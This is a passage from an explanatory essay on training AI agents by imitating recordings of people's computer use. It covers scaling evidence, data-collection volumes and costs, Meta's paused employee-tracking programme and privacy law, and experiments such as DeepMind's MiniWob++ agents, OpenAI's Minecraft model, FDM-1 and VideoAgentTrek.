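One reply is that the forecast is about performance. If a program does the accounts correctly, its employer may not care whether it understands them. Etzioni asked whether anyone would want to rely on GPT-3 to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Brown and colleagues had already tested it on analogy questions from older versions of that exam. It got 65% right, while the average applicant got 57%. In *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, Ober describes later work at the University of California, Los Angeles, that used puzzles GPT-3 couldn't have seen before. An upgraded GPT-3 solved 80% of them, while 40 undergraduates averaged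 just under 60%.

Yet the critics had identified a real weakness. When the same psychologists asked GPT-3 how to use a cardboard tube, scissors and tape to move gumballs from one bowl to another, it proposed bizarre solutions. Brown and colleagues had found it oddly bad at questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Lack of understanding matters to an employer when it makes failures hard to predict. An employer who has seen a person solve difficult analogies will expect that person to manage a simple task with tape, but GPT-3 could solve the analogies and still fail at the task.

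In *We tried learning AI from games. How about learning from players?* (2022), the games researcher Julian Togelius argued that GPT-3 never has to learn what its words mean, because it never acts or sees the effects of acting. When he asked it for his biography, the result included a made-up post at the University of Sussex and wrongly credited him with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He proposed training enormous networks to imitate actions by predicting what video game players will do next from what is on their screens. This is the argument from recorded computer use, applied to games instead of office software. He thought it was the most promising untried approach to more general AI, although he didn't expect it to "solve intelligence".

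So the grounding objection applies more to learning from text than to imitation in general. A recording of computer use shows some cause and effect, such as an error message appearing after someone presses a button. However, the model still learns only by observation. The recordings show the consequences of the demonstrator's actions, but rarely those of the actions the model would have taken.

### How far the analogy holds

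The analogy is strong mathematically, because the same loss applies to key presses and words. It is also strong for computer work that consists largely of text. Answering email, for example, is mostly reading and typing, so a model that can already write the reply needs to learn only a little about using the mouse.

It is weaker because text records an unusual amount of the thinking behind it. The writer of a published paragraph has chosen the point, cut the false starts and usually given some of the reasons, whereas a mouse path records only the movements of a hand. An auditor's report might explain over half a page why a payment looks suspicious, while a recording of the same auditor might show twenty minutes of scrolling and then one click on "Flag". A model needs some grasp of fraud to predict the report well but not to predict the scrolling, and the click gives it only one chance to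 learn why the payment was flagged.

Brown and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in text, where the loss weights every token equally, however much it matters. The problem is much worse in recordings. Suppose an hour of work is logged ten times a second, giving 36,000 steps, and only 20 of them involve a real decision. If training raised the probability the model gives to the right choice at those 20 steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the model would go from a poor clerk to a decent one, but the average loss would fall by only 20 × ln(0.9/0.5) / 36,000, or about 0.0003. Raising the probability of the ordinary pointer movements from 0.90 to 0.91 would lower the loss by about 0.011, which is 34 times as much, and nobody would notice the difference in the work. By Gao's reasoning, the model will eventually learn the decisions, once it has little left to learn from the pointer movements. With text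 there were enough tokens for that to happen. Developers can also help by logging only clicks and key presses, or by discarding the dull stretches.

In the paper that presented GPT-3, Brown and colleagues expected the scaling of pure prediction to hit limits. They wrote that virtual assistants and other useful systems might be better thought of as pursuing goals than as making predictions, and suggested adding images, learning goals from people, and reinforcement learning.

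### What came after imitation of text

For several years, most progress came from better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. The loss on OpenAI's main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could work through a problem usefully in written steps. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that over the same period, the programming tasks a model could complete grew from ones that would take a person about 30 seconds to ones that would take 4 minutes.

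The two measures diverged in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It could do tasks that took a person 40 minutes. Developers had used reinforcement learning before, largely to make chatbots give answers people liked better, but it now became a large part of training. According to Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress*, the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own reasoning model, R1, was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During this training, the model learns to catch its own errors and to try another approach when one fails. Togelius had joked in 2022 that training something like GPT-3 by reinforcement learning would finish in 2146. That may have been fair for a model starting from nothing, but developers started from models that could already predict text.

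Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared the prediction loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Prediction loss | Ability index |
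|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but came third in ability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 in ability with almost no change in loss. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without improving prediction at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded from OpenAI's own graph that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

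Prediction has since started to improve again. By November 2026 OpenAI's loss was below 0.8, and Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model from the same month that has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than its best public model.

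Scale alone explains less of this than the 2020 laws might suggest. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3 used. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), but the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of them. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work with Kaplan and is also at Anthropic, said many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He still called computation an important foundation of AI development.

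The effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest seemed to come from improvements that help only with a lot of computation, above all the switch to Transformers. They extrapolated this from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and their figures stop before the rise of reasoning models, so their findings don't contradict McCandlish. But the findings suggest that a clever method discovered in 2026 might have looked unimpressive on the computers of 2016.

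Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much of a model's ability the prediction loss captures. Premise 2 depends on a closely related question, which is whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly draws out those the model has already learned from prediction. Pachocki thinks it mainly draws them out. If so, most of what today's models can do comes from imitation, and imitating computer use might achieve as much. If reinforcement learning adds abilities of its own, GPT-3 is evidence only about the first stage of training. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 fits this second view more easily, since prediction had barely improved. Even so, reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right, and these systems reached that point by imitating text.

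## Whether enough recordings of people at work can be gathered

Premise 3 of the argument is that someone can gather enough recordings. Nobody knows how many would be enough, but the largest collection anyone has described can be compared with the text OpenAI used for GPT-3. That collection belongs to Standard Intelligence, the company behind FDM-1, and contains 11 million hours of screen video. About 6,100 people, each working 1,800 hours a year, would need a year to produce that much. FDM-1 trained on only part of it, according to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*.

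Whether this is more or less than GPT-3 had depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Amount in 11 million hours | Compared with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of video, at 100 minutes per million | 6.6 trillion | 22 times as many |
| Video frames, at 30 a second | 1.2 trillion | 4 times as many |
| Key presses and clicks, at 2,500 an hour | 27.5 billion | about a eleventh |
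| Real decisions, at 20 an hour | 220 million | about 1 in 1,400 |

The rate for video tokens is the company's own figure, but the rate for key presses and clicks is a guess. Someone typing steadily at 40 words a minute presses about 12,000 keys an hour, so a person who types a sixth of the time and clicks 500 times an hour makes about 2,500 key presses and clicks. The figure of 20 decisions an hour is only illustrative.

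The count of video tokens is the least informative, because most of those tokens describe a picture that may barely have changed. It also depends heavily on how well a model compresses video. Standard Intelligence says other companies' models use a million tokens for one minute of video. At that rate the same recordings would come to 660 trillion tokens but contain the same number of clicks. The count of key presses, if anything, overstates how much the recordings contain compared with text, since a key press is usually one character and a token of English text is about four.

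For text, a good ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. If the same ratio suited recordings, 6.6 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 330 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of GPT-3. If only the 27.5 billion actions are counted, they would be enough for a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2. FDM-1 learns to predict actions, not pictures, which is a reason to prefer the smaller figure, although the part of it that compresses video learns from the pictures.

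Standard Intelligence is more confident. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company describes computer use as now limited by computing power instead of data. That is believable as a statement about volume, since the company has more video than it has trained on, but it doesn't establish that the video shows people doing the work that the forecast is about.

### Where recordings could come from

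Public video is the cheapest source of recordings. Over two decades, people have posted millions of hours of film editing, live programming and video games online. These videos show the screen but rarely the keys pressed, so Standard Intelligence trained a second model to infer the missing actions. Training that model required 40,000 hours of recordings with logged actions, about 22 worker-years. Employees and contractors supply such recordings by running an app that logs their keystrokes and mouse movements, according to TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026).

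Money is not much of an obstacle. If contractors cost $30 an hour, 40,000 hours would cost $1.2 million and 11 million hours would cost $330 million. The larger sum is a lot for a start-up, but Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a company that collects training data from contractors. Storage costs almost nothing by comparison. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence*, an investor's account of the company of that name, describes a 30-petabyte store built for under $500,000, or less than five cents per hour of video.

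Public video is limited because people publish what others want to watch. Many people will watch someone model a gear in a design program, but few will watch an insurance clerk reconcile claims, and the insurer would not allow the recording. Contractors can record whatever a developer thinks to ask for, but they work without a real client or a file that has been going wrong for six months. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI effort, said in 2024, when he was head of Scale AI, that there was no pool of valuable data for agents "just sitting around anywhere", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

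Volunteers have contributed very little so far. OpenActionData offers a browser extension that looks for tasks that are hard for AI, such as using business software or an unfamiliar website, and asks permission to upload a recording. The project reports 38,432 installations and more than a million recorded sessions, but only 32 gigabytes of uploads. At the same number of gigabytes per hour as Standard Intelligence's recordings, that would be about 12 hours of video. Either the sessions are tiny or volunteers approved few of them for upload. The project promises a dataset that anyone can use for training, but its page doesn't specify a licence.

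According to Standard Intelligence, other open datasets are small too, and the largest has under 20 hours of recordings. The company has an interest in making its own collection look exceptional. Its figure also covers only video at 30 frames a second, so it excludes the annotated screenshots on which developers had trained most earlier agents. Archives of video game clips that log the player's button presses avoid the problem of missing actions, but they show people playing games rather than working.

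That leaves employers, who could record people's ordinary work, including every keystroke. Many already have the software. HRD's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* reports survey figures showing that 43% of US employers track keystrokes and mouse movements and 74% track screens, apps or web addresses. But employers generally collect this data to check up on people, and for that they may need only a count of keystrokes per hour, which is useless for training an imitator.

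### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' computer use specifically to train AI models. It told staff that software called the Model Capability Initiative would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta said its models were poor at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". This purpose fits the weaker version of the argument, in which recordings teach a model only how to use the interface.

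In another memo that week, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger aim of having agents do most of the work while employees directed and corrected them. A spokesman confirmed that the recordings would be among the training data and promised that Meta would not use them to assess anyone's performance.

Employees could not opt out. When some worried that the tool would see their Gmail, Platformer reports, Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the plan at a meeting that IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* dates to 30 April. In the leaked audio, he argued that models learn from watching very smart people, and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Blizine (2026) quotes him applying the same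 reasoning to computer use. Ordinary contractors might be adequate demonstrators if the aim is only to outperform the median adult, but Zuckerberg wanted agents that could work at Meta.

Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May, and some employees suspected that they were training their replacements. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on 12 May they put up flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition. The text, reproduced in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, demanded that Meta not collect computer-use data from permanent staff, contract workers or interns to train AI. It also cited a €91 million fine that an Irish regulator had imposed on the company in 2024 for storing passwords in plain text. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed, according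 to NDTV, which credits the figure to the BBC.

The programme was broader than the launch memo had suggested. On 29 May Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it covered more than 200 apps and websites, and that some employees had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. One employee, who analysed the log files with the help of an AI model, found that the tool also had access to the web addresses people visited, the text they copied and pasted, and their changes to code, and that it stored this material unencrypted. She thought this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". A Meta spokesman called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details. If she was right, Meta was collecting close to the kind of data that the stronger version of the argument requires, since the logs would record which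 menu item a person chose, what they did with the result and where they went next.

Meta made concessions on 2 June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. On 22 June, an internal security notice revealed that anyone at the company could have opened employee data in 45,000 database tables. The data included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The petition had warned of this kind of exposure. Meta announced the same day that it was pausing the programme, as Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) reports. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had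 improperly looked at the data. Bosworth later said that a researcher had put a processed copy in the wrong place and that nobody outside the company had broken in.

By mid-September Meta had neither restarted nor cancelled the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026). The company has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed.

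Meta would have gathered enough hours of recordings if it had continued. It had roughly 80,000 employees before the layoffs. If half of them were in the US and the tool ran throughout a 35-hour week, it would have matched Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours in about eight weeks. Just under nine weeks passed between the launch and the pause. The real total must have been lower, since Meta would not have installed the software everywhere at once and the software covered only approved apps. It also took occasional snapshots instead of continuous video.

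Accounts of how useful the recordings were conflict. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports an interview filmed in late June, in which Bosworth said the programme had been gathering too much of the same thing, and that variety matters far more than volume. He gave this as the reason Meta had let people opt out "a couple of weeks" after the launch. The June memo doesn't fit this explanation well. It came six weeks after the launch, let people opt out for only half an hour at a time, and cited complaints about personal data, battery life and control.

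In July, according to a Business Insider report that NDTV summarises, a Meta manager said the company had not used the recordings to train its latest models. Bosworth told a staff meeting the same month that they had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had tried the recordings only on experimental models. But Meta has not explained how it used them, and without a comparison of models trained with and without the recordings, Bosworth's remark is weak evidence that they helped. His point about variety is more persuasive, partly because it was awkward for him to admit.

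### Privacy law and the people being recorded

Meta could start with its US staff because American law barely restricts recording workers. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that no federal law limits worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers. California, Connecticut and Delaware, for example, require written notice, according to *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (TechTarget).

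In the European Union an employer needs much more than a notice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data and sets strict conditions for sensitive information such as health records. Employees' consent is not usually enough, because regulators rarely regard consent given to an employer as free. The purpose of the data also matters. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that employees' chats exist for their work, and that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. People also have a right to have their data deleted, but Meta said it would separate the recordings from employees' identities, which meant that it could not find and delete any one person's.

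Italy explicitly forbids electronic monitoring of productivity, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as when an employer suspects a serious crime.

The software ran only on American computers, but it still recorded Europeans, because it captured whatever they wrote to a recorded colleague. Sardeli thought even this indirect collection might break the law. Meta told its Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor the content of screens was part of the tool's "primary purpose". This defence is hard to reconcile with imitation learning, which depends on what the screen shows. Without that content, a model could not learn which invoice to query, though it might learn how a menu opens.

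Where the law allows recording, employers still depend on some goodwill. In a 2021 survey of 4,000 people by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, 54% said they would probably quit if their employer introduced surveillance. Far fewer people quit than say they will, and Meta's experience suggests that staff are more likely to organise complaints, and that companies will make concessions in response. An employer could also pay staff for their recordings, or recruit only volunteers. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering body IEEE, told TechTarget that other large technology companies may follow Meta if it avoids serious disruption and lawsuits.

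### What plentiful recordings would still miss

Some work is too rare to appear often in a collection of this size. Suppose one office worker in 10,000 restructures the debts of failing companies, and each of them handles two cases a year. A year of recordings from 6,100 randomly chosen office workers would contain, on average, about one such case. If one worker in 100 runs a monthly payroll, the same recordings would contain more than 700 payroll runs. Rare work is less of a problem for text, because a specialist can put the lessons of a career into one book. A developer could find specialists and pay them to record their work, but they are expensive, and someone has to know in advance which rare tasks will matter.

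This is less serious in the weaker version of the argument. A model that has already read the book on debt restructuring needs only to learn to operate the spreadsheet, and payroll recordings would teach it much of that. Ordinary recordings may also be valuable because they show people dealing with accidents. McGladrey pointed out that artificially generated examples lack people's unpredictable reactions to unexpected events, such as a window moving or changing size.

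The gap in confidential work is harder to fill, because the safeguards that let employees pause the recorder for sensitive tasks also keep those tasks out of the data. At Meta, the missing material might be a medical appointment or a complaint about a manager. At a law firm or a hospital, it could be most of the day's work, and the client or patient would also have a say in whether it was recorded. More hours of recording at Meta would not have filled this gap, because they would still have shown people working at a technology company.

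Screen recordings also miss what people say away from the computer. A recording of a saleswoman's screen may show her typing in a 15% discount, but not the phone call in which the customer threatened to buy elsewhere. A model trained on it would have no way to connect the discount to the threat, and might learn to give discounts at random. Recording her calls would capture the reason, but it would also record the customer, who doesn't work for her employer and may never have heard of the recording programme.

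## Models trained to copy screen, mouse and keyboard behaviour

According to premise 4, a model trained on enough recordings would act competently on both long and short tasks. Researchers have tested this on web pages, video games and desktop software, mostly since 2022. In several of the best-known experiments, imitation was followed by reinforcement learning, so only the results from before that second stage show what imitation achieved alone.

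### Web tasks with every action logged

In its 2022 study, *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, DeepMind tried cloning both alone and combined with reinforcement learning. It used MiniWob++, a set of 104 small browser tasks that grew out of World of Bits. The tasks range from clicking a button once to filling in a form to book a flight, and a program scores every attempt. DeepMind paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours, so the average demonstration lasted less than ten seconds.

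The model had no pretraining on text. Its input was a small image of the page, the instruction, and the browser's text description of the buttons and fields. DeepMind also supplied a list of the words each task would need, so the model could enter a name by choosing it from the list instead of spelling it. The researchers discarded the roughly 5% of demonstrations that had failed and cut many of the pauses from the rest.

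These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | People | Cloning alone | Cloning with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in a dialog box | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Click a button | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Copy and paste | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Find and delete a file by typed commands | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

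Over all 104 tasks, cloning alone averaged roughly 0.3, while cloning combined with reinforcement learning matched the human average. Cloning did well when one click finished the task and badly when a series of actions all had to be right, probably in part because an early mistake leads to situations the demonstrators never faced. Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than the combination. The flight task has more than 1.9 billion possible variants, but the demonstrations brought the model close enough to success that it could learn the rest from rewards.

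The study is weaker evidence about office work than it appears. Performance fell by 75% when DeepMind removed the browser's text description, and much desktop software provides no such description. DeepMind also trained each version only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

### Recovering the actions from video

DeepMind had a log of every click because people did the tasks in its own software. For public video, developers can infer the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which differs from a behavioural clone in what it can take into account:

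cloning: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the frame at that step, and T is the end of the video. The clone sees only what has already happened, so it has to predict what the person intends to do. The inverse dynamics model can also use what happened next. If a "K" appears in a text box, the person almost certainly pressed K, whatever their reasons. Copying text is harder to detect because it often leaves no mark on the screen, but the model can infer it when the same text later appears somewhere else.

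OpenAI first used this method on a large scale with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors played while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play identified key presses in new recordings with 90.6% accuracy. Models trained to imitate human play learned about as well when their labels came from an inverse dynamics model trained on only 100 hours of data, which would have cost OpenAI roughly $2,000 to collect.

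The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept the 70,000 hours that showed the right version of the game without logos or the player's face on top. They used the inverse dynamics model to label this video with the players' actions, then trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate the players by predicting their next action 20 times a second.

The clone learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 consecutive actions. But it averaged only 0.19 tables an hour, while the contractors averaged 5.44. This may be partly because it was faithfully imitating videos of people playing for all sorts of reasons, and OpenAI had no way to tell this model what to make.

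The model was then fine-tuned to imitate a narrower set of recordings, in which contractors built a simple house in ten minutes. It crafted 59 times as many items as before and began to make stone tools, a task that takes a proficient player 2.3 minutes.

The result that made the project famous, a diamond pickaxe, came only after reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded the model for each item on the way to the pickaxe and had it play about 1.3 million games of ten minutes. That comes to roughly 200,000 hours of practice, nearly three times the length of the videos. Contractors with the same goal and time limit did this well:

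| Item obtained within ten minutes | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Imitation was still essential. A model that began with random parameters earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. One that began as the original clone learned to build furnaces but not to smelt iron in them. Only a clone that OpenAI had first fine-tuned on videos of early gameplay reached the diamonds. OpenAI also had to penalise the model for drifting from the clone's behaviour, because otherwise it forgot skills it had copied before it could earn rewards with them.

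Some videos are easier to label. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a game-playing model that the chip maker NVIDIA trained on 40,000 hours of play in more than 1,000 games. NVIDIA's software could read the players' inputs from the video because the players had displayed them on screen for viewers, which office workers have no reason to do.

### How actions become tokens

A language model outputs each token from a fixed list, so a model of computer use needs a fixed list of actions. Each key press or release can be one token, but mouse movements are harder to represent. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the pointer could move in more than eight million ways between one frame and the next, and most would hardly ever occur in the training data.

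The usual solution is to split a movement into its horizontal and vertical parts and sort each part into bins. Standard Intelligence uses 49 bins per axis for FDM-1, which get wider as movements get larger. With 24 bins for each direction and one for no movement, shifts of 3 and 4 pixels might fall into different bins, while shifts of 800 and 1,000 pixels share one. This suits how people use a mouse, with a quick sweep towards a button followed by small corrections. FDM-1 also predicts the location of the next click with each movement, so that the steps add up to a sensible path.

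DeepMind's web agent instead chose the pointer's position from a 51 by 51 grid. This is simpler, but it leaves out the path the pointer takes, which matters for drawing or for rotating an object in a design program. Agents built on language models often write their actions as text, such as "click" followed by two coordinates, and have the same limitation.

### FDM-1

FDM-1 is the closest anyone has come to testing the stronger version of the argument, in which recordings of computer use are the pretraining data. Standard Intelligence announced the model in February 2026, according to MPost's *Standard Intelligence Launches FDM-1* (2026).

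The company's inverse dynamics model, which was trained on the contractors' 40,000 hours, starts with every action in a clip blank and fills in the ones it can predict most confidently. It uses those to help predict the harder ones, and repeats this until no blanks remain. It might fill in a typed word early and the copy command for a later paste near the end. Standard Intelligence used this model to label its collection of 11 million hours.

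The next problem was fitting long recordings into the model's input. Screen video is awkward to compress because the amount of information changes abruptly. A recording of a pointer crossing an empty desktop contains almost none, while scrolling through a contract fills every frame with new text. Standard Intelligence trained a video encoder, a separate network that compresses frames, by hiding parts of the data and having the network predict them. The encoder lets FDM-1 fit 100 minutes of video into a million tokens, while OpenAI's Minecraft model could take in only about six seconds at a time.

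Finally, the company trained FDM-1 by behavioural cloning on part of the labelled video. FDM-1 did not start from a language model and does not write out any reasoning before it acts. But its training data also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to give it some grounding in language. That is four times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

Standard Intelligence compared a model trained on automatically labelled video with one trained on the contractors' logs. It tested them on typing, memory for words, memory for symbols, hitting targets with the pointer, operating parts of an interface, and computer-aided design (CAD), with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. The model trained on automatic labels did better on targets, symbols and interfaces but worse on typing and words, which the company attributes to errors in those labels.

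The six tests measure components of computer work, as a typing test measures one skill an accountant uses. Standard Intelligence describes FDM-1 as the first model with the long-context training needed to become a coworker in CAD, finance and engineering, but none of the tests involves keeping accounts or finishing an engineering project. The comparison of two kinds of training data also doesn't show how FDM-1 would perform against a person or another agent.

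The demonstrations are more impressive but harder to interpret. In one, FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender, a 3D design program. In another, it finds a bug in a mock banking app by trying out as many states of the app as it can. The gear demonstration used virtual machines that can save their state and restart from it repeatedly, so we can't tell from it how often the model would succeed on its first attempt.

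Standard Intelligence, which had six employees at the time, later raised $75 million to train its models with far more computing power. The company said it expects "superhuman performance on general computer tasks" from the FDM series but did not announce a successor to FDM-1.

### Adding recordings to a model that already has language

The weaker version of the argument needs recordings only to teach an existing model how to operate software. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba that handles text and images. They collected about 10,000 hours of YouTube videos such as Excel tutorials. To find the useful parts, they trained a small program to detect the mouse pointer and kept the 7,377 hours in which it was visible most of the time. Their inverse dynamics model extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 videos.

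Many of the labels were wrong or missing. In a test on recordings with known actions, the first stage of labelling found 76% of clicks but only 8% of individual key presses, such as Enter, which may change little on the screen. When people checked 500 labels from ordinary online videos, they judged 66% correct.

The researchers trained the Qwen model on the labelled videos and then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of clean human demonstrations. They tested it on OSWorld-Verified, which consists of 369 tasks on a desktop computer running the Ubuntu operating system. The model's success rate rose in stages:

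- 4.5% before any of this training.
- 9.3% after training on the clean demonstrations alone.
- 14.1% after training on the videos and then the demonstrations, with up to 20 actions per task.
- 15.8% with up to 50 actions per task.

Without the videos, raising the limit from 20 actions to 50 made no difference. Lu and colleagues think the long tutorials, which averaged 39 actions, taught the model to keep going and to recover from mistakes.

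The videos clearly helped, but they were not the only source of the gain. Before each action, the researchers inserted a short explanation of its purpose, which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote using the screen before and after the action and a transcript of the presenter's words. The model therefore also learned from another language model's account of why people did things. Most office recordings have no presenter explaining each step.

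A success rate of 15.8% is also low by current standards. Leading commercial agents scored between 78% and 83% on OSWorld in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Those agents run on much more capable models, so the gap doesn't measure how much video can contribute.

### Predicting the screen instead of the action

The start-up Induction Labs pretrained its model Photon-1 without any action labels. According to the company's published figures, which GMagazine summarises, Photon-1 has 106 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and trained on 575 million frames of computer demonstrations taken one second apart. That is about 160,000 hours, or 18 years, of video.

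Photon-1 learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame. Doing this well requires anticipating what the person at the computer will do. For instance, a dialog box for saving a file opens when the person chooses "Save". Induction Labs calls what the model learns an implicit policy. The company then used fewer than 35,000 examples of computer use to teach the model to issue actions, before training it further by reinforcement learning on virtual machines.

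The finished Photon-1 model beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, on Induction Labs' own test of computer use. Its pretraining took 4.4 × 10²² operations, about a seventh of GPT-3's. If the result holds up, this method can produce a computer-use agent with very little compute. But Induction Labs has not released the test, and the score came after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much Photon-1 could do by imitation alone.

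### Whether larger clones pay more attention to the screen

A clone can predict actions well without learning what it should. Suppose a player holds down the key for walking forward for three seconds, and the log has 20 entries a second. A model that always repeats the previous action will predict 59 of the 60 entries correctly, but it will keep walking when it reaches a wall. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The standard example is a driving model that learns to brake whenever the brake light is on, because in its training data the light is almost always on when the driver brakes.

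Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, examined whether scale reduces the problem. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of experienced players in a range of 3D games and trained clones with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters. For the largest, the error in predicting key presses followed this curve:

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

D is the number of frames in the training data. The error is the perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so a perfect predictor would score 1. Doubling the data reduces the second term by about 15%. According to the formula, increasing the data from 30 million frames to 500 million lowers the perplexity from about 1.146 to 1.129, and no amount of data would take it below 1.111. The exponent is not comparable with the smaller one, 0.095, that Kaplan and colleagues found for text, because their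 formula has no constant term.

To measure causal confusion, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and checked how much the model's predictions changed. A model that only repeated its past actions would make the same predictions as before. The predictions changed more for larger models and for models with more data, except when the dataset was very small. This supports premise 4 only up to a point, because the measure kept rising even after models had begun to overfit their training data. A model can therefore rely on the screen without using it well.

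Actual play improved less smoothly with model size. In a simple shooting game, where the score was hits made minus hits taken, the four models scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 from smallest to largest. In a hovercraft race, the largest was no faster than the second smallest. The researchers themselves judged the models' play in Quake, DOOM and two Roblox games, and they preferred the largest model's. They did not know which model they were watching, but they saw only the best of three attempts at each section.

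A model trained to imitate behaviour can miss a crucial action, as one of the Quake tests shows. The player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, the models never pressed all three, because skipping a button changes so little of the overall behaviour that training hardly penalises it. Adding the text "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially.

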